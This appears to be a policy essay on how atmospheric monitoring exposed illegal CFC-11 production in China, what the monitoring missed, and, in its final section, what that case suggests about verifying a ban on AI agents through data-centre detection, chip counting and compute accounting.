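If a plant loses 5 per cent of its CFC-11 and foam makers lose 20 per cent of the rest, the share emitted is 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.20), or 24 per cent. Emissions of 13,000 tonnes would then require production of about 54,000 tonnes, with about 41,000 still in the foam. The table compares this with two other combinations of loss rates. All the rates are illustrative but within the ranges TEAP reports.

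| Plant and use | Lost at the plant | Lost in foaming | Share emitted | Production needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-run plant, refrigerators | 0.5% | 10% | 10.5% | 124,000 tonnes |
| Average plant, building panels | 5% | 20% | 24% | 54,000 tonnes |
| Crude plant, spray foam | 10% | 25% | 32.5% | 40,000 tonnes |

TEAP used a more detailed model and concluded that somebody had probably made 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year from 2012 onwards, a tenth to a fifth of peak world output. Governments had reported 142 tonnes for 2014 and none after that. The estimate depends heavily on how people used the gas. TEAP notes that losses from spray foam could in theory exceed 50 per cent, in which case production of less than 26,000 tonnes would be enough to explain the emissions.

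TEAP traced the CFC-11 to foam partly by ruling out other explanations. Aerosol makers had cheaper hydrocarbons, makers of soft foam for mattresses had cheap dichloromethane, and few of the large cooling machines that used CFC-11 were still running. Scrapped refrigerators could not explain the increase either. Releasing 13,000 tonnes a year would have required scrapping at least 35 million more refrigerators of the size common in Asia than usual, and China reportedly scrapped about 15 million in total. One company in Hebei had been shredding old foam to make lightweight bricks, but TEAP calculated that this released at most 850 tonnes a year.

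Hu Jianxin, a Peking University professor and member of TEAP's task force, drew the opposite conclusion from the gap between production and emissions. He told Caixin that 7,000 tonnes of extra emissions from eastern China would mean illegal use in the tens of thousands of tonnes. "The market for polyurethane is only so big," he said. "Who uses so much illegal CFC-11?" Caixin assumed that a tenth of the gas escapes and calculated illegal use of 70,000 tonnes, more than China's whole quota for HCFC-141b.

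China's foam market was large enough to absorb this much CFC-11, however. Rigid foam made with CFC-11 was typically about 12 per cent CFC-11 by weight, so 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes would produce roughly 330,000 to 580,000 tonnes of foam. TEAP puts China's output of rigid polyurethane foam in 2017 at about 1.75 million tonnes. If all the CFC-11 stayed in China, between a fifth and a third of the country's rigid foam would have contained it. That is less than the majority that traders described to EIA, but still more than a few rogue workshops could have used. EIA estimated that up to 3,500 small and medium-sized companies could have switched to CFC-11, according to Global Insulation. Divided among that many companies, TEAP's total comes to only 11 to 20 tonnes each.

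Some of the gas may have left the country. One seller told EIA that white agent containing CFC-11 could be exported without a licence, and another company said it could label the mixture as HCFC-141b. Developing countries imported up to about 7,500 tonnes of HCFC-141b a year in such mixtures, so illegal drums could have been shipped among legal ones. But TEAP found no sign in customs records of a substantial trade in CFC-11. The latest seizure any government reported was 50 kilograms in Turkmenistan in 2014.

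### Who could have made so much?

TEAP reviewed 22 possible sources of new CFC-11, including unlikely ones such as volcanoes and burning rubbish. It considered the most likely sources to be small, crude plants making low-grade CFC-11 that was good enough for foam, and large HCFC-22 or HFC-32 plants adapted to make CFC-11.

Small plants are cheap to build and can operate in rented premises, which fits the accounts of EIA's informants, who described producers moving often to avoid inspectors. But TEAP expected each plant to make only 100 to 2,000 tonnes a year. Even at the upper limit, it would take 20 to 35 of them to supply the estimated total. At the output of the Shandong company, it would take 36 to 64, all operating at once, with new ones replacing any that closed. TEAP therefore thought small plants were unlikely to have made all of the illegal CFC-11.

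A single large plant could make 30,000 to 50,000 tonnes a year, so one or two would have been enough. But their owners had a legal business to lose. Governments also told TEAP how they monitored HCFC-22 plants, which led TEAP to consider these plants less likely to be responsible. TEAP still kept them among the leading candidates because they had the necessary equipment.

Either kind of plant would need large quantities of carbon tetrachloride as its raw material. TEAP calculated that making 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes of CFC-11 would require 45,000 to 120,000 tonnes of it. Chemical companies can't avoid producing some carbon tetrachloride when they make chloroform and dichloromethane. They may sell it only for approved uses and must destroy the rest, so an illegal buyer lets them earn money from waste.

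The need for carbon tetrachloride also narrows down where the CFC-11 could have come from. Up to 305,000 tonnes was potentially available worldwide in 2016 beyond what legal customers needed, and only China had enough spare capacity to supply CFC-11 production on the scale TEAP estimated. International trade in carbon tetrachloride was too small to have supplied that much production elsewhere. This agrees with the air measurements, but it rests on capacity and does not identify any company that sold carbon tetrachloride illegally.

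TEAP's draft had said that large firms were unlikely to risk their reputations by knowingly using CFC-11 in foam. The final version dropped this sentence, citing Volkswagen and Enron as large companies that had knowingly broken the law. TEAP also thought the quantities were too great for small, local blenders of white agent to have handled alone. It did not accuse any larger company, and neither the press nor EIA found one that had made or sold CFC-11 on the necessary scale. After China's first criminal prosecution, EIA said the production sites the authorities had found could not account for the estimated output.

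### What officials knew

Officials in Shandong knew about illegal production before the scientists announced their findings. A provincial environment office described it as "quite vigorous" in 2016, and Shao wrote in 2017 that foam makers were still using a large volume of illegal CFC-11. The manager of a legitimate chemical company told The New York Times that local governments deliberately ignored the illegal activity, and the telephone warnings before inspections suggest that some officials actively helped.

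The evidence about the national government is less clear. In January 2018, four months before the first paper on the emissions, it tightened controls on carbon tetrachloride and ordered unlicensed companies to stop selling it as a by-product. It may have acted because it knew about the CFC-11 trade, but carbon tetrachloride is also toxic and harms the ozone layer itself. The environment ministry had recorded 14 cases of illegal CFC-11 production between 2010 and mid-2018, yet in May 2019 its spokesman said earlier investigations had not found large-scale illegal use in foam. The ministry could have known about individual factories without realising how much they made between them. The passages of the Shandong reports quoted in The New York Times include no total either.

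## Did the emissions stop, and what can monitoring still miss?

Chinese officials raided illegal factories within weeks of the first press reports, and by 2019 CFC-11 emissions had fallen back to about their 2008–2012 level. But that earlier level probably included some illegal production, so the fall doesn't prove that every factory had stopped.

### Raids, fines and meters

In July 2018 China's environment ministry closed two illegal CFC-11 plants. One, behind a seafood-processing workshop in Dandong, Liaoning Province, contained two sets of equipment and 145 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material. The other, in an idle building at a machinery works in Mengzhou, Henan Province, held 32.6 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride and 29.9 tonnes of finished CFC-11. In May 2019 officials closed a third plant, in a disused resin workshop elsewhere in Henan, and found another 13 tonnes of CFC-11.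 China gave these details to the other parties in UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019). By October 2019, one Dandong suspect had surrendered and another was on the run. Five people from Mengzhou were on bail. Police had arrested two suspects over the third plant and were looking for two more.

The ministry also inspected foam makers and the companies that blend ingredients for them. Between August and October 2018 its officers visited 1,172 companies and tested material from 394. The ministry said material from ten companies contained CFC-11, according to Cooling Post's *China promises crack down on illegal ODS*. After laboratory retests, officials fined six companies a total of 1.4 million yuan, an average of roughly $35,000 each. In the summer of 2019 they visited another 656 companies in 11 key provinces, tested material from 322 and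 sent samples from 37 for retesting.

Officials found less evidence of CFC-11 use than EIA's investigators, who had heard 18 companies admit to it. After EIA published its investigation, the authorities checked 19 foam companies, cleared 12, detected CFC-11 at one and kept six under investigation, according to EIA's *Illegal CFC-11 production*. Some companies may have exaggerated their use of it to a potential customer. Others had time to get rid of the evidence once newspapers reported the story, and some factories had already been getting telephone warnings before inspections.

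Controls on carbon tetrachloride probably mattered more than visits to foam makers. Inspectors could not watch thousands of foam makers at once, but only 16 companies in China produced carbon tetrachloride as a by-product. From June 2019 the ministry kept inspectors at all 16 every day, in two-week shifts, to follow the chemical from production to sale. It also ordered the companies to install meters that report their output online. Seven had installed them by the end of September, and every plant in production was to be required to have them from 2020.

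Other measures made CFC-11 easier to identify and report. The ministry bought 50 portable detectors for the provinces, set up six testing laboratories and began two more. Ten makers of HCFC-22 paid for a hotline that offered informants between 50,000 and 500,000 yuan, about $7,000 to $70,000. The government also started revising its 2010 regulation to raise the fines, which had been too small to deter anyone making CFC-11 in bulk.

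### Seven hours' production

TEAP, the treaty's technology panel, estimated undisclosed CFC-11 production at 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year. At that rate, producers could have replaced the 29.9 tonnes from Mengzhou in four to seven hours. Chinese authorities destroyed only about 84 tonnes in all the cases they handled between 2010 and 2018, Cooling Post reports. The carbon tetrachloride from the two raids in 2018 would have made about another 160 tonnes. Undisclosed production from 2007 to 2019 totaled 320,000 to 700,000 tonnes, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *CFC-11*.

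This comparison is a little unfair, because a raid shows only what a factory has in stock that day. A plant that makes 1,000 tonnes a year and ships its product every ten days would rarely hold more than 27 tonnes, so the stock at Mengzhou could have belonged to a busy operation. But even if three such plants had each made 2,000 tonnes a year, the most that TEAP expected of a small plant, their combined 6,000 tonnes would have been at most 15 per cent of the estimated output. Either the authorities missed most of the plants, or most had closed before the raids, or TEAP's estimate is too high.

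### Why the parties named no country

The parties discussed the emissions at a working-group meeting in Vienna in July 2018 and adopted their first decision on them in Quito that November. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/3*, they expressed "serious concern", asked their scientific and technical panels for reports, and asked every government to disclose any possible breach that might have contributed to the emissions.

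Rigby and colleagues had traced much of the increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China by the time the treaty's parties held their next full meeting, in Rome in November 2019. The United States asked China whether it had corrected its production reports to include the illegal CFC-11, and what it had done about the companies that used it. Japan said the emissions had called the treaty's credibility into question. Delegates spent most of the last day on the text and debated at length whether to name a country, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *31st Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2019).

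The parties named no country, and neither decision found any in breach. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXI/3*, any party that learns it has exceeded its CFC-11 limit should explain the circumstances "without undue delay". The parties also reminded each other to correct old reports and include unintended production. They encouraged governments to consider banning the use of controlled chemicals as well as their production. Europe had done this for CFCs around 2000, and it worked well against smuggling.

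The treaty's own arithmetic made such a finding difficult. Its limits apply to everything made in a country, including what criminals make without the government's knowledge, but the parties judge compliance on reported tonnages. They had a scientific estimate of how much gas had escaped from a region, which isn't a figure for production. China could report with certainty only the CFC-11 that its officials had found, and they had destroyed it. The treaty subtracts whatever a country destroys by an approved method, so if the destruction qualified and took place in the same year, the sum would be:

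42.9 tonnes made − 42.9 tonnes destroyed = 0

The CFC-11 that the three plants had already sold would still count against China. But someone would have to know how much they had sold, and officials found no production records at Dandong.

### How far emissions fell

At the same meeting in Rome, Montzka presented early evidence that emissions were dropping. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II*, the signs that had exposed the illegal production had all reversed. The concentration of CFC-11 in the air was falling faster, the difference in concentration between the hemispheres was narrowing, and the plumes that reached Hawaii and the Korean island of Jeju contained less of it.

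Two studies published in February 2021 estimated the fall in emissions. Montzka and his colleagues found that worldwide emissions fell by 18 ± 6 Gg in one year, from about 70 Gg in 2018. Researchers working with the stations at Gosan and Hateruma found that eastern China emitted 5.0 ± 1.0 Gg in 2019, about 10 Gg less than in 2014–2017. The last row of the table subtracts the eastern China figures from the worldwide ones. The peak years are 2014–2017 for eastern China and 2018 for the world. Worldwide emissions had been at a similar level since 2014.

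| CFC-11 emissions, Gg a year | 2008–2012 | Peak years | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 56 | 70 | 52 |
| Eastern China | 7 | 15 | 5 |
| Everywhere else | 49 | 55 | 47 |

The estimates agree that China's CFC-11 emissions fell, but differ on how much. *Banked CFC-11 contributes to an unforeseen emission rise* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate for the whole of China that fell much less than the one for eastern China, from 13.9 Gg in 2017 to 10.9 Gg in 2019. The two estimates cover different areas and both have wide error margins, but the national total for 2017 is lower than the average for eastern China alone in 2014–2017, so at least one of them must be quite inaccurate.

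Liu and colleagues also revive the argument that old foam caused much of the original increase. Earlier models each gave all building foam a single fixed life of 25, 50 or 75 years. Liu's team let lifespans vary and assumed that China, where refrigerators account for more of the foam than buildings do, scraps its foam sooner and loses more gas when it does. With no illegal production, their model gives worldwide emissions of 43 Gg a year for 2014–2018, with a range of 26 to 56. The top of that range is close to the bottom of the measured range, 69 ± 10 Gg. They conclude that TEAP overestimated illegal production, and consider 25,000 tonnes a year more plausible.

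Liu and colleagues may be right that the total was lower, because nobody knows how long old foam lasts. But their central estimate still leaves 26 Gg a year unexplained, and scrapping can't easily account for the later fall in emissions. In their model, China's emissions from old products drop only from 11 Gg in 2017 to 10 Gg in 2019. Measured worldwide emissions fell by a quarter in one year, and millions of owners are unlikely to have stopped throwing out refrigerators all at once. Liu and colleagues also take China's inspections as evidence that there was no large-scale use. That evidence is weak, since inspectors may have found CFC-11 at so few companies because they were bad at finding it.

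The return of emissions to their 2008–2012 level does not prove that undisclosed production stopped, because TEAP later concluded that it had begun around 2007, well before emissions started to rise, at 10,000 to 40,000 tonnes a year. TEAP also estimated that 15,000 to 40,000 tonnes still came from new production or recent stocks in 2019. Chipperfield and colleagues estimated that emissions that year were 1,000 to 50,000 tonnes above what the bank alone should have released, a range so wide that illegal production could have almost ended or barely fallen.

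More recent evidence from China concerns CFC-12, which factories usually produce alongside CFC-11. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,814 measurements made at three Chinese stations in 2024 and found that the country's CFC-12 emissions had fallen by 72 per cent since 2016, from 12.7 to 3.6 Gg a year. If CFC-11 production had resumed on a large scale, extra CFC-12 would probably have escaped too, although a careful producer could destroy or sell the by-product. The treaty's scientists have also completed a new four-yearly review. They have published its executive summary and will release the full report at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

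### Did exposure cause the fall?

Scientists exposed the trade in May 2018, the authorities cracked down that summer, and emissions fell sharply the following year. The obvious explanation is that each step caused the next. *Research shows emissions of banned ozone-depleting substance are back on the decline* (2021), a University of Bristol press release about the two studies, says more cautiously that the crackdown "likely contributed" to the fall.

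That caution is justified, because production seems to have started falling before anyone outside China had heard of it. Plants that make CFC-11 also release carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12. In eastern China, CFC-12 emissions dropped suddenly around 2016 and carbon tetrachloride emissions around 2017, one to two years before CFC-11 emissions fell. The most likely reason for the delay is that CFC-11 escapes mainly when workers blow foam, so foam makers would have kept releasing it while they used up their stocks. The researchers date the fall in production to 2017–2018.

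Chinese officials had their own reasons to act. Shandong's environment office knew about the trade by 2016, and the national government had tightened its controls on carbon tetrachloride before the first scientific paper appeared. So some of the fall in emissions would probably have happened without any exposure.

It is much less likely that the whole decline would have happened without the exposure. The ministry had dealt with 14 cases of illegal CFC-11 production since 2010, yet emissions had risen, stayed high for five years and still not fallen worldwide by 2018. It was only after the publicity that the ministry inspected more than a thousand companies in one campaign, stationed people at every source of carbon tetrachloride and answered other governments' questions about its progress. Exposure probably turned a partial decline into a rapid one. It is impossible to say how much it added,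 because the local crackdown, the new controls and the publicity overlapped within about two years.

### The damage to the ozone layer

Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that the unexpected emissions from 2012 to 2019 totaled between 120 and 440 Gg. They got the low figure by assuming that, without new production, emissions would have continued along their 2002–2012 trend. They got the high figure by comparing the measurements with TEAP's estimate of what the bank should have leaked. The low figure leaves out any illegal production already under way before 2012, because its emissions would be counted as part of the normal trend.

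Each 1,000 Gg of extra CFC-11 delays the recovery of the ozone layer by about three years worldwide, measured as the return to its state in 1980:

120 Gg × 3 years ÷ 1,000 Gg = 0.4 years
440 Gg × 3 years ÷ 1,000 Gg = 1.3 years

The delay in the Antarctic ozone hole's recovery is longer, between 0.5 and 3.1 years. At worst, the emissions will thin the ozone layer by about 0.1 per cent worldwide and by 1 per cent over Antarctica in September. These effects are too small to see in any one year. According to NOAA (2026), the weather made the Antarctic loss greater in 2026 than the year before, while long-term recovery stayed on track.

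The damage was small mainly because the emissions were brief. At the same average rate, each further decade of emissions would have added about 0.5 to 1.5 years to the worldwide delay, not counting the CFC-11 that would later escape from the foam.

Much of the illegal CFC-11 is still in that foam. The Ozone Secretariat estimates that it added about 300,000 tonnes to the world's bank, an increase of 20 per cent. Researchers studying eastern China estimated that the bank there had grown by at most 112,000 tonnes, so if the Secretariat's figure is right, most of the extra foam is somewhere else. At the usual leak rates for intact foam, 300,000 tonnes would release 1,500 to 4,500 tonnes a year, and more when people demolish the buildings or scrap the refrigerators. Liu and colleagues calculate that if every country had begun in 2025 to collect discarded foam and destroy 85 per cent of the CFC-11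 in it, this would have roughly halved emissions between 2025 and 2100. Starting in 2030 would cut them by 42 per cent.

### What the air measurements missed

Atmospheric monitoring caught the illegal CFC-11 industry but missed a good deal of its production. If TEAP is right about the years from 2007 to 2012, producers made between 60,000 and 240,000 tonnes of CFC-11 without causing any alarm. Scientists noticed the problem only when emissions rose. In atmospheric measurements, steady illegal production looks the same as a bank that leaks slightly faster than expected, and the size of the bank was too uncertain to tell them apart. The baseline therefore included emissions from any illegal production already under way when scientists set it.

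Even an abrupt start can go unnoticed if it is small enough. Natural variations in the stratosphere typically shift the worldwide estimate for a single year by about 6 Gg. If 24 per cent of new CFC-11 escapes promptly, as from an average plant that supplies makers of building panels, the production hidden by that variation is:

6 Gg ÷ 0.24 = 25 Gg, or 25,000 tonnes a year

At $2.20 a kilogram, that amount would sell for $55 million. Averaging over several years lowers the detection threshold but delays discovery. A station downwind of the factories can detect much smaller amounts. The emissions estimate for eastern China in 2019 had an uncertainty of 1 Gg, equivalent to about 4,000 tonnes of production.

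Few places have such a station. Eastern China accounted for about 60 per cent of the worldwide fall, give or take 30 percentage points, which is close to its share of the earlier rise. In the table above, emissions from everywhere else rose by about 6 Gg and then fell by about 8 Gg, at the same time as eastern China's. These extra emissions might have come from other parts of China, or from foam makers abroad who bought from the same suppliers. The changes might also be partly an error in the estimates, since the uncertainty in the 8 Gg fall is almost as large as the fall itself. Even less is known about where CFC-12 emissions come from. Ma and colleagues could attribute 22.6 per cent of worldwide emissions in 2024 to China, and nobody has attributed the rest to any country.

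Monitoring was also slow. At TEAP's estimated rate, producers made 200,000 to 350,000 tonnes of CFC-11 between the start of 2013 and the end of 2017, before any scientist had published a paper about it. Montzka presented the uneven decline of CFC-11 at two scientific meetings in 2016, but he was still asking whether the winds had caused it. If somebody had told governments then, they might have begun looking for factories, at the risk of chasing a false alarm. In Rome, the parties asked their scientific panel to explore ways of passing on such preliminary findings.

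### HFC-23 and leaking feedstock

As with CFC-11, atmospheric measurements show higher emissions of HFC-23 than governments' reports account for. HFC-23 is a by-product of making HCFC-22 and one of the most potent greenhouse gases that the treaty controls. Factories are supposed to capture and destroy it, but running the equipment costs money and yields little to sell.

Very little HFC-23 is stored in foam or old equipment, so uncertainty about the size of that bank can't explain this gap. Factories might be releasing gas they report as destroyed, they might be producing more than they calculate, or governments might not know about some plants. Each explanation would call for a different remedy, and a worldwide total isn't enough to tell which is correct.

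Governments have been slow to settle the matter. Discrepancies between monitoring and reporting were among the more contentious issues at their meeting in November 2025, according to IISD, a research institute that covers the negotiations. A year later, in Kigali, the treaty's panels presented an update on HFC-23. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties asked for more scientific analysis and encouraged governments to share emission estimates based on air measurements, but kept the sharing voluntary.

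Feedstock leaks are a larger problem for the ozone layer, and they are legal. The parties had assumed that factories would lose only 0.5 per cent of their feedstock, but Reimann and colleagues project an average loss of 3.6 per cent from 2024 to 2100 if nothing changes. At that rate, about 6,400 tonnes of the CFCs made for feedstock in 2024 would escape, rather than 900.

These leaks could delay the recovery of the ozone layer at middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's summary *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*. That is several times the worldwide delay from the illegal CFC-11, although the two measures are not identical. Leaks on this scale also make it somewhat easier for a dishonest producer to hide. When scientists detect more of a feedstock chemical than they expected, careless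 but lawful factories are now a plausible explanation, and the only way to rule them out is to find out how much each plant leaks.

### Who will pay for the stations?

China told the other parties in 2019 that it would build its own network to monitor ozone-depleting substances, starting construction in 2021 and measurements in 2022. Measurements from inside the country, like those from the three stations that Ma and colleagues used, can be valuable because emissions from only part of eastern China can be measured well from Gosan and Hateruma. But a government that owns the stations can decide what to publish, and the parties have only invited each other to share CFC-11 data. Gosan was useful in 2018 partly because South Korean scientists could measure Chinese emissions without China's permission.

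Monitoring gaps remain elsewhere. At the Kigali meeting in November 2026, governments discussed new stations in poorly covered regions, particularly in the global South. They acknowledged the need but adopted no decision because they could not agree on matters such as how the stations would operate in host countries. They also discussed financing, data-sharing and liability. A host government may reasonably wonder what it gains from a station that could provide evidence against its own industry.

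Existing measurements are not secure either. In September 2026 the World Meteorological Organization warned that the world was losing its ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). Both networks that detected the CFC-11 emissions depend heavily on the United States. NOAA, a US government agency, runs one, and NASA has long helped pay for the other, AGAGE. Scientists trusted the 2018 finding partly because two separate networks had recorded it, but American budget cuts could weaken both at once.

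## What could reveal covert use of AI agents?

A government that banned AI agents would need a way to find people who kept using them in secret. The detection of covert CFC-11 emissions is an encouraging precedent only if secret use of agents also leaves traces that outsiders can measure.

Five facts exposed the covert use of CFC-11: foam makers released some whenever they used it, the gas spread worldwide, it lasted for decades, it had no natural source, and scientists could check the total in the air against governments' reports. The table compares CFC-11 on these five points with the signals that might reveal covert AI agents.

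| Signal | Does use produce it? | Where can outsiders detect it? | How long does it last? | Innocent sources | Total to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 in the air | Yes | Worldwide | Decades | Old foam, but nothing in nature | Reported production |
| Power use and heat | Yes | At large sites | While the chips run | AI services, other computing, heavy industry | Electricity records, which do not show the purpose |
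| AI chips | No, they only make it possible | In factory and sales records | Several years | AI services | Chips made |
| Network traffic | Yes | Where somebody has installed a monitor | As long as somebody stores it | AI services, people | Declared work, at monitored sites |
| Traces on websites | Yes, if the agent goes online | On each site separately | As long as the site keeps its logs | People | None |
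| Insiders | Yes, if staff know | Wherever one comes forward | Years | Mistaken or malicious reports | None |

No signal for AI has all five properties. Chips come closest, because only factories make them, they last for years, and people can count them. But a chip count measures the capacity to run agents, not their use, just as a count of foam machines would have measured the capacity to make foam, not the use of CFC-11.

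Covert agents could run in a data centre unknown to the authorities, or in a known one whose operator misreports its work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same distinction. It covers the development and mass deployment of powerful AI models rather than a ban on agents, so its conclusions apply here only in part.

### Finding undeclared data centres

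Computer chips turn the electricity they use into heat, and a large data centre needs conspicuous equipment to get rid of it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, asked how small a data centre must be to escape each detection method. They measured size in H100-equivalents. Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and a chip with twice its computing power counts as two.

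A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW). It would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but the cooling towers or large chillers it needs are unusual on a building of that size. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. An image classifier developed by Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, though four is a very small sample. Smaller data centres tend to have cooling equipment that looks like that of ordinary commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on this one study and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

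Electricity records could narrow the search, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. But smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. A utility would notice a new 10 MW customer but could not tell from the size of the load whether it was running AI.

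Someone would then have to visit the data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, though this is probably an undercount. China's environment ministry inspected 1,172 foam companies in three months of 2018, so a first visit to every large site seems feasible. Visiting every data centre above 0.1 MW would be a much bigger task, because the same estimate puts their number at 10,000 to 30,000.

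Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers could find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody was trying to hide them. A deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape notice, although they consider the upper end of that range difficult to conceal. One of the eight proposed agreements they review would monitor any group of more than 16 H100s, a threshold about 600 times smaller than the smallest sites that satellites reliably reveal.

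*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on AI research, and it also separates those aimed at covert projects from those for declared organisations and declared chips. It bases the ranking within each group on an informal judgement of costs and benefits, not on trials.

Even a perfect search would only locate data centres, not show which ones run banned agents, because a data centre running them gives off the same kind of heat as one translating contracts.

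### Counting chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue for tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, because covert sites may be hard to detect and separate data centres can increasingly work together as one. The chip supply chain, by contrast, is narrow. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only ASML of the Netherlands builds the lithography machines for them. Chinese inspectors had a similar opportunity with carbon tetrachloride, because 16 companies produced it as a by-product while thousands made foam.

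Inspectors would begin by counting the chips in declared data centres and installing cameras to make sure that none left. Scher and Thiergart think governments could do this immediately if they gave each other access. Later, chips might confirm their own location by replying to servers around the world, since the delay in the reply limits how far away the chip can be. For that, manufacturers would have to make the chips more secure against tampering. The sum resembles the one for CFC-11:

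Unaccounted chips = chips made − chips scrapped − chips declared

CFC scientists compared governments' reports with an independent measurement of the air, whereas chip inspectors would compare one set of records with another, as investigators in the 1990s compared exports with imports. Comparing records works as long as manufacturers and buyers do not leave out the same chips.

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. The table shows the largest operation that could be hidden if inspectors accounted for all but 1 per cent or all but 5 per cent of that computing power. It assumes one kilowatt for each H100-equivalent, as Koopmanschap and Barten do. The last row divides the total into groups of 128 linked chips, which Scher and Thiergart use as an example of a unit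 that can generate text efficiently.

| | 1 per cent error | 5 per cent error |
|---|---|---|
| Missing H100-equivalents | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Power needed to run them | 200 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Groups of 128 | About 1,560 | About 7,800 |

The smaller gap is as large as Colossus 1 was in February 2025, when it was the world's biggest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI. The larger gap is nearly three-fifths of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had in 2025 for research, training and customers combined.

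These are upper limits. Some of the missing chips might be broken, in storage or miscounted, and a single 200 MW site would be hard to overlook. But an inspector who has only the total cannot tell bad bookkeeping from a secret operation, just as atmospheric scientists could not tell steady illegal production from a bank that leaked slightly faster than expected.

An error of 5 per cent would be good by present standards. Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about 1.5 on either side of the central estimate, because the group works from financial reports, company statements and press coverage. Governments with access to the manufacturers' books would have a far more accurate count of the chips made.

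Finding out where the chips went is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million units to the company that owned them, but had identified the sites of only 15 per cent. They expect that further work could trace much of the remainder and still leave around a million untraced, which is the 5 per cent case. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so auditors could cover most of it quickly and would spend most of their effort on the many smaller owners. Some chips also leave legal channels. Smugglers may have taken $3 billion worth to China through Malaysia, according to trade data mentioned by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

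The computing capacity that a fixed percentage could hide also grows each year. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, total computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, and the capacity to run agents, which also depends on memory and the links between chips, grew by a factor of 4.6. If the total has grown by a factor of 2.6 since the end of 2025, it is now about 52 million H100-equivalents, and 1 per cent of it is 520,000. Li and Bye (2026) calculate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models. One per cent of those chips could run at least 100,000 agents, and perhaps several million.

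The worldwide air measurements had a blind spot of similar size, since they could have missed production equal to roughly 6 per cent of peak CFC-11 output. That much was tolerable for a while, because a little illegal gas does only a little damage to the ozone layer. Whether a few illegal agents would be equally tolerable depends on the reason for the ban. If governments want to limit how much work agents take over from people, hidden agents matter in proportion to their number. If they fear that one very capable agent could cause a catastrophe, 99 per cent compliance might not be enough.

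### Telling agents from permitted services

Inspectors who know about a data centre and have counted its chips still have to find out whether it runs agents. When a language model translates a contract, it receives text and produces more text. To turn the same model into an agent, a programmer adds software that carries out the model's answer, for example by clicking a button in a browser, then returns the result to the model so that it can produce the next step. This cycle repeats until the task is finished. The chips do the same kind of calculation in both cases, and the added software can run on an ordinary computer somewhere else.

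Legal feedstock use caused a similar difficulty with CFCs, but an inspector could at least check the recorded tonnage against the amount of end product, whereas an AI service has no physical product to weigh.

Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check what chips are doing, and think each could eventually provide meaningful evidence by itself. They studied only operations that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

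| Check | What it could verify | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Which models, data and code the chips used | Some versions already common, but with severe security problems |
| Taps on the links between chips | Whether the data exchanged match the declared work | Possible to add to existing chips, but much still to design |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Possible to add to existing chips, but with unsolved technical problems |
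| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | Ready, with uncertain effectiveness |
| Interviews with staff | Any violation that staff know about | Well-established method, with uncertain effectiveness |
| National intelligence | Any violation, including hidden sites | Already in use, but hard for other countries to confirm |

The checks that rely on people are therefore the closest to ready, while the technical ones offer more detail but need more work. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart similarly thought that most of the methods they examined would need years of research, and that physical inspections could often replace them in the meantime. They were more optimistic about a secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip and check its work, and thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten still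 described the technical solutions as unfinished.

Most of this research aims to detect the training of new models, which takes far more computing than running a finished one. The difference matters for "compute accounting", in which a data centre tries to show that it had no capacity left over for anything forbidden:

Unexplained chip-hours = (chips × hours) − chip-hours of verified work

A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can verify 95 per cent of its work, 360,000 chip-hours remain unverified, enough to keep 500 chips busy all month. That remainder would be reassuringly small under a rule against training very large models, but not under a ban on agents, because 500 chips are enough for nearly four of the 128-chip groups described above.

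Scher and Thiergart's preferred way of classifying work has the same limitation. They suggest restricting the flow of data in and out of each group of chips, so that the group can still answer users' requests but cannot take part efficiently in a large training run. This would distinguish training from use, but enforcing a ban on agents requires distinguishing agents from other uses.

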